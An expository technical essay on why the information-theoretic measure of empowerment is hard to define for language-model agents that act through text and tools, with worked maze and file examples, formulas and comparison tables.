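# Why state-space empowerment is ill-defined for language-model agents acting through text and tools

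## What empowerment measures and what it must be given

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its own future. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a motive that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. They suggested that an agent with nothing particular to do should keep its options open, and empowerment quantifies those options. Early studies used simulated creatures on grids and simple mechanical systems such as a pole on a cart. More recent work, such as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), applies the measure to language-model agents, which have no body and act by writing text.

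OpenAI's Dots are agents of this kind. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases for its user, depending on which accounts and services the user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot also has its own computer, and the user sets its goals and limits. An email from a dot changes the recipient's inbox and may change what the recipient does that afternoon. A purchase changes a bank balance, a shop's stock and perhaps a courier's route. A user deciding whether to connect another account would want to know how much difference the extra access makes, and empowerment looks like the right sort of quantity to measure that.

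### How a language-model agent acts

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software called the harness. The model writes text, the harness executes some of it, and the model reads the results. The parts that the harness executes are called tool calls, such as a search, a file edit or a shell command. The harness also stores the model's memory and selects what the model reads next.

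*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the available tools, a description of the local machine and the user's request. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can take hundreds of rounds before the model stops calling tools and writes its final message. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute when the total passes a threshold.

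The closing message is often the least important part of an agent's output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. But the model itself has only produced text, and the harness or a program it started changed the files.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Imagine that one person sets a light switch at random while another, in a different room, sees only the lamp. With sound wiring the lamp gives away the position of the switch completely, which is worth one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. With a cut wire it is worth nothing. If a fault makes the lamp do the opposite of the switch 11% of the time, the lamp is worth about half a bit. This quantity is mutual information: how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action A and a later outcome S′,

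$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

where H, the entropy, is uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If nobody ever flips the switch, the mutual information is zero. The wiring alone is described by a channel, which here means the rule that gives the probability of each outcome when an agent is made to take a given action. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input. A working switch has a capacity of one bit even if nobody ever flips it.

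Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the environment, to its own sensor:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the sensor reading after the sequence ends, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. The sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all n actions in advance and observes nothing until the end.

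### The maze

The standard illustration of empowerment is a maze, which the survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) takes from the earliest work. An agent stands on a square grid. At each step it can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. These five actions give 5ⁿ sequences of length n. The sensor reading is the agent's position at the end of the sequence.

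Nothing in the maze is random, so the action sequence determines the final position and H(S′|A) is zero. That leaves only H(S′) to maximise, and it is greatest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one sequence for each reachable cell and giving those sequences equal probability. Empowerment then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

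An agent on a grid without walls has 25 possible two-step action sequences. Five end where they began, either by doing nothing twice or by making a move and then its reverse. Eight end on a neighbouring cell, two for each of the four neighbours. Four end two cells away in a straight line, and the last eight end on the four diagonal cells, two for each. The agent can therefore reach 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 cells, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. If every sequence ended on a different cell, empowerment would be log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. It is lower because some sequences end on the same cell and so can't be distinguished by their final position. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the general formula for n steps as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

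Walls lower empowerment by different amounts in different places. In their ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the most cramped position, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the most open one, where it can reach 46. The agent has the same 3,125 five-step action sequences at every position. Having many actions is therefore not evidence of high empowerment, and an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has none.

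With noise, empowerment can no longer be found by counting outcomes and has to be computed by maximising over distributions of action sequences. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why the maximisation is needed with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the outcome carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the action. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximising distribution gives the last action a probability of one half. The maximum is usually found with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts from equal probabilities for all sequences and measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average under the current mixture. It then shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats both steps until the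 estimated capacity stops changing.

Noise also makes it matter whether the agent can observe between actions. In the deterministic maze, observing doesn't help, because the agent can work out in advance where every sequence of actions ends. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they report a case, due to Philippe Capdepuy, in which it raised empowerment. Their expectation fits a small grid better than it fits a dot, whose sensible next step often depends on the contents of a web page or a correspondent's reply. An open-loop dot would have to write all its tool calls before reading the first result.

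### Why the channel must be interventional

A channel has to describe what actions cause, which can't be established from records of an agent's behaviour alone. Suppose a dot sends a reminder whenever the calendar shows a meeting, and the meetings then take place. In the records, reminders and meetings always occur together, so their mutual information is high. But the calendar entry accounts for both, and the meetings might well have taken place without reminders. To learn what the reminders do, somebody has to send or withhold them regardless of the calendar and see what changes. Salge and colleagues therefore build the channel from the probability of each outcome when an experimenter sets the action, which can differ from its probability when the agent chooses that action for its own reasons.

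Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the procedure as a thought experiment. They remove the agent's controller, keep the "empty shell" of its body, and drive its actuators from a random source independent of everything else in the world. Any correlation that later appears between that source and the sensors must have come through the actions. Intervening also provides outcomes for actions the agent never took, which no record contains. These outcomes matter because capacity ranges over every way of choosing actions, including those the agent never uses.

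This requirement has exceptions. Klyubin and colleagues note that observation alone can be enough under certain conditions, such as in a simulation where the experimenter sees the system's complete state at each step. It is trivially enough in the maze, because the rules for moves and walls define the channel.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Researchers also call the capacity "potential empowerment" because it describes what an agent could influence. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction to Capdepuy and complain that modern papers do not always maintain it.

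In the two-step grid, potential empowerment is 3.70 bits for any agent at the starting cell, but the amount an agent realises depends on how it chooses its moves. An agent that picks each move at random realises 3.54 bits, because it reaches some cells more often than others. An agent that always walks north realises zero, even though it changes position at every step. Its actions never vary, so the outcome carries no information about them.

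Agents that maximise potential empowerment also behave differently from agents that maximise effective empowerment. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an agent on a mountain that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit, where it could take any route down, and stays there. Agents that maximise effective empowerment go down by different routes. Ji and colleagues define the input as a "skill", which selects one way of reacting to events, whereas the 2005 papers used a fixed list of actions. The agent can therefore respond to what it meets on the way.

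Potential empowerment is the more natural choice for judging the risk an agent poses, because it covers what the agent might do if its instructions changed or it were successfully attacked. It is also much harder to obtain. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the maximising distribution only to score a state and does not claim that anyone will behave that way. The paper also shows that closed-loop empowerment over T steps cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions. This bound is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on the environment, but for the same reason it is not very informative. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* estimates effective empowerment instead.

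### Sensor readings and states

In the 2005 definition, the channel ends at the agent's own sensor. Klyubin and colleagues chose this because they wanted a quantity that an organism could in principle work out for itself, without a "god's eye view" of the world. They point out that a neurosurgeon may notice you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control.

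Much of the later work, including that of Jung and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, measures state-space empowerment, in which the channel's output is the state of the environment rather than what the agent observes. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) even presents this version as the 2005 definition. The notation may have contributed to the change, since S stood for the sensor in the original papers and stands for the state in most machine learning today. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment using only the actions and observations that pass between agent and environment.

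The choice of sensor makes no difference in the maze, because the agent's position is the whole state and the sensor reports it. It matters once the agent can move something it cannot see. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment on an open grid with a pushable box. When the sensor reported the positions of both agent and box, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, or from 61 distinguishable outcomes to about 221. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent moved the box just as much as before.

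*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that in any deterministic world where actions affect the sensor only through the state, empowerment over observations cannot exceed empowerment over states, and that the two are equal only if the sensor distinguishes all of those states.

For a language-model agent, empowerment measured at the agent's input could differ greatly from empowerment measured over the state of the world. The input-based measure counts an email only to the extent that some trace of its effects comes back as text the model reads. The user, and even more the recipient, will care about the effects that never come back. The state-space version is attractive for safety because it can include those effects, but it requires someone to define the state.

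### The inputs

Before anyone can calculate a capacity, five things have to be in place. The third column of the table gives candidates for a dot.

| Input | In the maze | For an agent such as a dot |
|---|---|---|
| Set of actions | Four moves and doing nothing | Single tokens, whole messages or tool calls |
| Output variable, with a partition | Final position, one outcome per cell | Text the model reads back, files, account records, other people's conduct |
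| Channel | The rules for moves and walls | How websites, programs and people respond, from a given starting point |
| Horizon | n steps | A number of tool calls, one run of the agent, or a stretch of calendar time |
| Agent-environment boundary | Controller on one side, body and maze on the other | The model alone, or the model together with its harness, memory and computer |

A partition is a decision about which outcomes count as the same and which as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It differs only if the outcome includes what the reader felt and saw on the way, not just which page lies open at the end. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision with a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Jung and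 colleagues make it by adding a little artificial noise to deterministic simulations of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. Without the noise, almost every action would lead to a very slightly different state, and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere.

Empowerment can also fail to reflect constraints beyond the horizon. Salge and colleagues remark that, with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field.

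Theorists who use the measure generally state these dependencies explicitly. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines empowerment only for a fixed starting state, horizon and map from states to outputs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment, given the dynamics, the horizon and a convention about resolution. The paper also requires anyone comparing two systems to report that convention and use the same one for both.

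The boundary between agent and world gets the least attention, probably because animals and robots come with one. Their actions leave the controller through muscles or motors, and observations enter through eyes or cameras. Salge and colleagues wrote that artificial intelligence outside robotics could also benefit from empowerment, but would need a clear interface between agent and world as a substitute for embodiment. The harness is the obvious candidate for a language-model agent. It determines which pieces of text take effect as tool calls and which results come back, much as a body determines which nerve signals become movements. But the harness also stores the agent's memory and rewrites the history that the model reads, which seem more like functions of a mind than of a body.

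### Three meanings of "ill-defined"

Someone who calls empowerment ill-defined for a given agent may be making any of three complaints.

One reason empowerment can be undefined is that an input is missing. For example, nobody can calculate the empowerment of an agent in a maze without knowing where the walls are. More precise measurement would not help, because the formula has no value until a channel is specified. The remedy is to supply the missing input, if it exists.

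Another objection is that even when every input is specified, one of them is an arbitrary convention that affects the value. The choice of which hand turns the page is worth one bit or zero, depending on whether the outcome includes which hand was used, and either definition is acceptable. Many respectable quantities depend on a convention, and stating it is often enough. The dependence becomes a serious problem when an equally reasonable convention would change the conclusion. On the grid with the pushable box, the cells beside the box have the highest empowerment if the output includes the box's position. If it doesn't, all cells have equal empowerment, and an agent seeking empowerment has no reason to move.

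The remaining complaint is that the value exists but nobody can estimate it. A noisy grid with a horizon of 20 steps has about 95 trillion action sequences. The capacity is still well defined, but the computation needed for the procedure that Jung and colleagues describe grows with the square of the number of sequences. Enumerating them is therefore infeasible, and anyone who wants the capacity must find a shortcut or accept an approximation.

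Fixing an interface, meaning the available tools, the observations and the number of steps, can make empowerment well defined. This is a strong answer to the complaint about missing inputs, provided that the environment's responses can be described with probabilities. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about conventions, because a different interface could be equally justified. It also doesn't make the capacity easier to compute.

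## Token sequences as the set of actions

Specifying an agent's interface starts with listing its actions. A robot's builder can do this by looking at the motors, but for a language-model agent the list depends on how someone divides up the text. The model produces tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens make up messages, some messages contain tool calls, and a single tool call may start a script that makes many more calls. Any of these could serve as the action in the definition of empowerment.

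### The unit of action

Suppose an agent has to rename 30 files. It could send 30 messages of 200 tokens, each with one call to a renaming tool, or a single 200-token message with a script that renames them all. The folder ends up the same, but n, the number of actions, can range from 1 to 6,000, depending on which method the agent uses and whether each message or each token counts as an action.

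| Unit | What counts as an action | n with separate calls | n with a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Any entry in the vocabulary | 6,000 | 200 |
| Message | Any string of tokens up to a length limit | 30 | 1 |
| Tool call | Any call that the harness accepts | 30 | 1 |
| File operation | Renaming one file | 30 | 30 |

Messages and tool calls give the same count here only because each message contains exactly one call.

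The choice of unit need not affect the capacity. Salge and colleagues treat an open-loop sequence as one atomic action, so 1,000 tokens chosen in advance are the same input as one 1,000-token message. But fixing the number of steps makes the capacity depend on the unit. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that text environments execute a command only when it is complete. If the shortest valid renaming call takes 20 tokens, an agent at the start of a message has no influence over the files within ten token-steps. Within ten calls it can rename ten files, and with a script it can rename all 30 in one call. Ji and colleagues avoid a fixed number of steps by reading the outcome at a random time, but the average wait still depends on the unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average wait is about 100 steps, which is half a message if each step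 is a token and 100 messages if each step is a message.

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, must also choose what counts as one action. In *GEM*, a toolkit for such training, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) consider a single token, a complete response and the whole interaction, and settle on the complete response. If every token is an action, a run has thousands of steps and each needs a reward. Treating the whole interaction as one action gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly, because there is only one step to count.

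*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested token-level and turn-level versions of one training algorithm on small models, using a simulated shop and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The turn-level version did better in all five comparisons. The margins were slight in the shop (0.75 against 0.73 for one model) and larger in Sokoban (3.74 against 2.90 for another). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven token-level steps. Most steps add one token to the text, but the step that ends a message also adds a whole block of tool output.

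These results show which unit makes learning easier, but that unit may not measure influence correctly. Researchers also still use tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first assigns credit to a whole action and then divides it among the tokens, so that an action doesn't count for more just because it is longer.

### How many bits a message can carry

An action cannot carry more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions available. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. For a message of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V the limit is

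$$\log_2 V^L = L \log_2 V,$$

which for 1,000 tokens comes to about 16,600 bits. Allowing shorter messages as well makes practically no difference, because almost all the possible strings have the maximum length.

The number of distinguishable outcomes also limits empowerment. If the harness searches each message for one of four moves and ignores everything else, a message of any length carries at most 2 bits. If the harness instead saves the message to a file and the outcome is the file's contents, empowerment reaches the full 16,600 bits.

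Without a length limit, the set of messages is infinite. The capacity may still be finite, since an agent that controls one lamp has a capacity of at most one bit however many messages it can write. In the file example, though, capacity grows with every extra token and has no maximum. Theorists usually exclude this case by assuming finite sets. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* relies on finite sets to show that a maximum exists. Deployed agents meet this condition because their harnesses limit message length. That limit then becomes one of the inputs to the calculation, and doubling it doubles the upper bound on capacity.

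Treating tokens as actions can also make empowerment trivially high. In the token-level formulation that *SeeUPO* (2026) describes, the state is the user's request followed by all the tokens so far. Within a message, different token sequences always lead to different states, so empowerment is 16.6 bits per token everywhere, even for a model with no tools. When *SeeUPO* takes whole responses as actions, it uses the state of the environment instead. Li and colleagues also take whole responses as actions, but their state is still the conversation history. Two studies could therefore use the same actions but compute empowerment over different kinds of state.

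### Many strings with one meaning

Many different strings mean the same thing. The shell commands `rm report.txt` and `rm ./report.txt` delete the same file, and there are thousands of ways to ask for a meeting. An agent gains no influence from having more ways to say one thing. This is a common objection to treating text as action, but the definition of empowerment already allows for it.

To see why, sort the actions into groups so that all the actions in a group have identical effects, meaning that they give every outcome the same probability. Let C be the group to which action A belongs. Since A determines C, the information that A carries splits into two parts:

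$$I(A;S') = I(C;S') + I(A;S' \mid C).$$

The last term is the information that the exact wording adds about the outcome once the group is known. It is zero because wording has no effect on the outcome within a group. Merging synonyms therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged for every distribution over actions. The capacity is also unchanged, because the agent can produce any distribution over groups by using only one member of each. This is why the agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state, has a capacity of one bit.

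Exact synonyms are rarer in email than in shell commands, because a curt request may get a different reply from a polite one. By the equation, merging the two requests loses exactly I(A;S′|C), which is small if tone has little effect on the reply.

Synonyms make the channel harder to estimate from data. Suppose 1,000 different messages are each sent once, and each is followed by the toss of a fair coin. The true mutual information between message and toss is zero, but a naive calculation from the records gives about one bit, because each message appears with only one result and so seems to predict it perfectly. Merging synonyms would help. Salge and colleagues describe an approximation that keeps only one of several action sequences with the same end state, but it requires first finding out which sequences lead to the same state.

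### Possible messages and likely messages

Capacity covers every action the agent could take, which causes few problems in a maze. But the possible strings of text include the password to every account the agent's tools can reach, working attacks on undiscovered software flaws, and the most persuasive letter anyone could write. All of these count toward an agent's potential empowerment, even if it would never produce them. A program that emits random tokens has the same potential empowerment as the best model in the same harness, because capacity depends only on the channel.

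Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) reject this way of counting in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. They include only the options an agent knows how to use, arguing that a possibility is worthless to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it. The wider count is still useful for judging risk, since an attacker who takes over the agent may supply the password.

The obvious fix is to count only the messages that the model is likely to write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how few these are using a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. It compares raw text predictors with versions that have had alignment tuning, which turns a predictor into an assistant. At the start of a response, the branching factor could be as high as 12 in the raw model and as low as 1.2 in the assistant. If it stayed at 1.2 for 1,000 tokens, the model's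 messages would have an entropy of about 263 bits, less than 2% of the 16,600 bits that the vocabulary allows. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

Such a restriction makes effective empowerment depend on the text the model is given and on the sampling temperature. Yang and colleagues found that the amount of information in the prompt affected where the branching factor started and how fast it fell, and that inserting unexpected text could raise it again. Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely token, matters even more. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt leads to a single message and effective empowerment is zero, even if that message deletes a company's records.

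*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* makes the choice explicit by maximising over a stated set of agents. One suitable set would be a single model under many instructions. An experimenter could give the model goals from a list and measure how much information the outcomes carry about which goal it received, much as Ji and colleagues do with skills. This measure would count the accounts that the model can open and leave out those whose passwords it cannot find. The result would depend on the list, so two agents could rank differently on a list of programming tasks than on a list of negotiations.

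### What the software does with a string

Text has no effect until some program interprets it. In GEM, a Python tool finds blocks of code in the model's output and executes them, while a search tool finds a query and sends it to a search engine. The same line of text could be run as a calculation by one tool and sent as a query by the other.

Much of what a model writes never reaches a tool. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their reasoning in one block and their action in another, where the environment reads only the action block. Across four environments and several small models, action tokens made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the output. In Sokoban, the model's uncertainty over action tokens correlated with how much success varied between runs (0.54), but its uncertainty over reasoning tokens showed almost no correlation. Reasoning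 affects the environment only by influencing the action the model then writes, so counting every token as an action greatly overstates the number of ways the agent can intervene.

When an agent has a shell or code interpreter, every program the interpreter accepts is an action, including programs that call the other tools or install new ones. A list of named tools therefore no longer describes what the agent can do. Merging synonymous actions also becomes harder, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Limits on running time and memory make the question decidable in principle, but deciding it is usually infeasible for programs of realistic length.

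### Acting on what the agent has read

Open-loop sequences poorly describe an agent that reads each result before acting again. Suppose a shop answers every order with a random six-digit code and completes the purchase only if the agent's next call repeats the code. The outcome is whether the purchase goes through. An agent that reads the code can choose either outcome, so its capacity is one bit. An open-loop agent must write its second call before the shop generates the code, so it succeeds one time in a million and its capacity is about half a millionth of a bit.

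Gregor and colleagues built a grid with the same difficulty. Its cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard between those where only left and right are safe moves and those where only up and down are. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment in this area was low and fell further as the sequences grew from one step to six, but an agent that observed its position learned to travel safely to different parts of the area. Feedback can therefore matter a great deal even on a small grid, although Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios.

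Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information misleading. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that mutual information measures correlation, which feedback increases. If an agent always places the order and always confirms it, its second call repeats the shop's code, so its actions and observations share about 19.9 bits. But all of that information went from the shop to the agent, which always makes the same choices.

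Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, therefore replaces mutual information with directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

O stands for the observations. Each term is the information that the actions up to step i give about the observation at step i, beyond what earlier observations give. For the agent that always confirms, every term is zero. If it confirms half of its orders at random, the directed information is one bit. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over agents that may react to what they observe. It is never lower than the open-loop value for the same observations, because the maximum also covers agents that ignore their observations.

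Feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which each result depends only on the latest action. It can when the channel has memory, as Capdepuy and *To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) both note. The shop has memory because it stores the code. File systems, inboxes and online accounts also have memory. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that when a controller's job is to reduce uncertainty about a system's state, observing the system improves on the best open-loop result by at most the number of bits the controller observes.

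Directed information makes the definition fit agents that read results as they act, but the maximisation then covers far more options. An agent that picks one of ten possible second calls in advance has ten options. If it can wait to see which of ten results its first call returns, it has ten billion ways to assign a second call to each result. Whoever calculates empowerment must again decide whether to count all of these or only those the model would follow.

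The unit of action affects this comparison too. An agent with a code interpreter can run a script that places the order, reads the code and submits it, all as a single action. The agent therefore has the full bit of control over the purchase even under the open-loop definition.

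## Choosing which outcomes count as different

After deciding what counts as an action, an analyst still has to decide what counts as an outcome. In the maze, each cell is a predefined outcome. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* also starts from a set of environment states and treats each observation as a view of one of them. There is no such predefined set for an agent that edits files, calls websites and writes to people. The main candidates for outcomes are the full contents of every machine the agent affects, the text the agent reads next, and a coarser description that the analyst chooses.

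### What could stand in for the state of the world

Suppose two outcomes count as different whenever any bit in memory or on disk differs on the affected machines. Many shells save each command in a history file, and many servers log the requests they receive. The commands `rm report.txt` and `rm ./report.txt` delete the same file but leave different lines in the history, so they lead to different outcomes under this definition. If every action leaves its own text in a log, every action leads to a different outcome, and empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of possible actions, whatever else the agent's tools can do.

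Salge and colleagues describe the same failure in the maze. If the agent senses its position and every action it has taken, it can distinguish all its action sequences, and its empowerment is equally high in every cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving out the logs. But that is already a judgement about which differences matter, and it isn't always right, because some important outcomes, such as bank transfers, are little more than log entries.

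The text the agent reads next is easier to obtain, because the harness already has it. After the restart, it might be one line reporting that the service is running. How much of the world this text covers depends on how a programmer wrote the tool's messages. The analyst also has to exclude the conversation so far, because it contains the agent's own messages.

A coarser description might record whether payments work, which files changed and who received a message. It can ignore log entries and wording, but somebody has to write it, and a description that suits a shop won't suit a laboratory. Using such a description also gives up one of the original attractions of empowerment, which Salge and colleagues present as independent of any task, because choosing which outcomes count is a lot like choosing a goal. They suggest using the choice of sensor to direct an agent. If the sensor reports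 only location, an agent that seeks empowerment will concentrate on changing its location.

### Why a finer partition never lowers empowerment

Let S′ be a detailed description of the outcome and T a coarser one that an analyst computes from it by merging some outcomes. Since S′ determines T, the information that S′ gives about the action A splits into two parts:

$$I(A;S') = I(A;T) + I(A;S' \mid T).$$

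The last term is the information lost by merging. It cannot be negative, so I(A;T) is never greater than I(A;S′). This holds for every distribution over actions, so it also holds for the maximum. Processing an outcome cannot add information about the action that led to it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. *Prediction and Empowerment* uses the same argument to show that a finer partition of observations never carries less information about a hidden quantity.

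Merging outcomes can reduce empowerment, even to zero, whereas merging synonymous actions leaves it unchanged. In a deterministic world with N reachable outcomes, an analyst can sort them into any number of groups k from 1 to N, and empowerment will be log₂ k. The formula gives no reason to prefer a particular k. A rule to choose the most informative partition would always permit the finest one, which would again count differences in log files as different outcomes.

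The inequality holds when the agent chooses its actions in advance, but it can fail for directed information when the agent reacts to something the coarse description omits. Suppose a status page announces at random whether a service will close at noon. The agent posts a matching notice, which has no effect, and the service then closes or stays open as announced. If the observations include the announcement, the directed information from actions to observations is zero, because the announcement already determines the outcome. If the analyst records only the state of the service at noon, the notice predicts it perfectly, and the directed information is one bit.

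An appendix to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* states a data-processing inequality for directed information. This example meets the theorem's conditions but violates the inequality, so the theorem needs a further condition, such as the absence of feedback. A calculation that coarsens a reactive agent's outcomes should still include whatever the agent reacts to.

### A ranking that reverses

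Agent X can write any contents to a 1,024-byte scratch file. At eight bits per byte, X has 8,192 bits of empowerment if different contents count as different outcomes. Agent Y can turn each of ten independent services on or off, which gives 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits of empowerment.

If the outcome includes both the file and the services, X has 8,192 bits and Y has 10. If it includes only the services, X has 0 bits and Y still has 10. If it includes the services and only the first byte of the file, X has 8 bits, which is still fewer than Y. Adding the second byte gives X 16 bits, which is more than Y.

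All of these calculations are correct, and the facts about the file and the services could justify either ranking. If the services are a hospital's record systems and nobody ever opens the file, most people would say that Y has more power. If a scheduled program runs whatever the file contains, X may be able to do far more than Y. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens to the file, and calculating the capacity more precisely won't help.

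*Prediction and Empowerment* describes a general version of X's situation, in which an agent whose actions set an m-bit variable has m bits of empowerment over it, even if the variable is unrelated to anything of interest. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) addresses a similar problem inside an agent. The agent's actions are edits to its own representation of the world, such as adding, removing or refining a part, and the outcome is the resulting representation. Exact empowerment counts representations that differ in form as separate outcomes, even if they have identical consequences for behaviour. The paper fixes this by projecting the outcomes onto goals, which in one example reduces the capacity from log n to zero.

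The same remedy would settle the ranking of X and Y if someone listed the goals. But for a general-purpose agent, a complete list of goals is no easier to write than a list of world states.

### Doing without world states

Another option is to drop world states from the definition. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, David Abel and colleagues start from an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each next action from the history so far, and an environment is any rule that gives the probability of each next observation. Two outcomes count as different only if the observations differ.

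Defining empowerment over actions and observations suits a language-model agent well. The actions are the strings the harness accepts and the observations are the strings it returns, so the definition doesn't require a description of the internet's state.

Abel and colleagues generalise directed information so that it can relate actions in one period to observations in another. Empowerment becomes

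$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(A_{a:\min(b,i)}; O_i \mid A_{1:a-1}, O_{1:i-1}).$$

The actions run from step a to step b, the observations from step c to step d, and the maximum is taken over Λ, a set of agents. The expression min(b, i) excludes actions after the observation. Unlike ordinary directed information, the formula also conditions on actions before step a, which removes a possible common cause. For example, if the action at step 1 determines both the action at step 3 and the observation at step 4, the action at step 3 is not counted as influencing that observation. With a = c = 1 and b = d, the formula gives Capdepuy's closed-loop empowerment.

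The output is a whole sequence of observations, so an agent that switches a service off and then on again gets credit for the interruption if it observes the service going down. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out, for a similar definition over states, that scoring the whole trajectory never gives a lower value than scoring only the final state, because the trajectory includes that state.

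Abel and colleagues define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, which is the same quantity as empowerment but measured in the opposite direction. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. Their main result is that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof is short because agent and environment are both rules for producing the next symbol from the history, and differ only in what the symbols are called. The information that flows from actions to observations measures both how much the agent influences the environment's output and how much that output responds to the agent.

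The paper illustrates this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets and is therefore more empowered. The result also implies that an agent has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions. For a language-model agent, empowerment is how much the text that the harness returns depends on the agent's actions.

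### Echoes and unread effects

An echo command prints whatever follows it, so its output depends on its input as fully as any tool's can. If the call uses 20 tokens of a 1,000-token message, the other 980 can come back unchanged, carrying about 16,300 bits, or 98% of the maximum for the message. An error message that quotes the faulty call has nearly the same effect, even for an agent with no working tools. Such errors can also inflate empowerment estimates made from transcripts.

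Abel and colleagues use an example of this kind in a proof. They show that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same periods cannot exceed a limit set by how much information the symbols can carry. To show that plasticity alone can reach this limit, they describe an agent that repeats each random observation as an action. By symmetry, an agent that writes random symbols reaches the maximum empowerment in an environment that repeats them.

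The table compares X, Y and an agent whose only tool is an echo command, assuming that X's tool returns "saved" whatever the file contains, that Y's tool lists the services currently running, and that the machines keep no logs.

| Agent | Contents of the machines | Text the agent reads next | Services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, which writes the scratch file | 8,192 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Y, which sets the ten services | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
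| Agent with an echo command | 0 bits | about 16,300 bits | 0 bits |

Each way of describing the outcome puts a different agent first.

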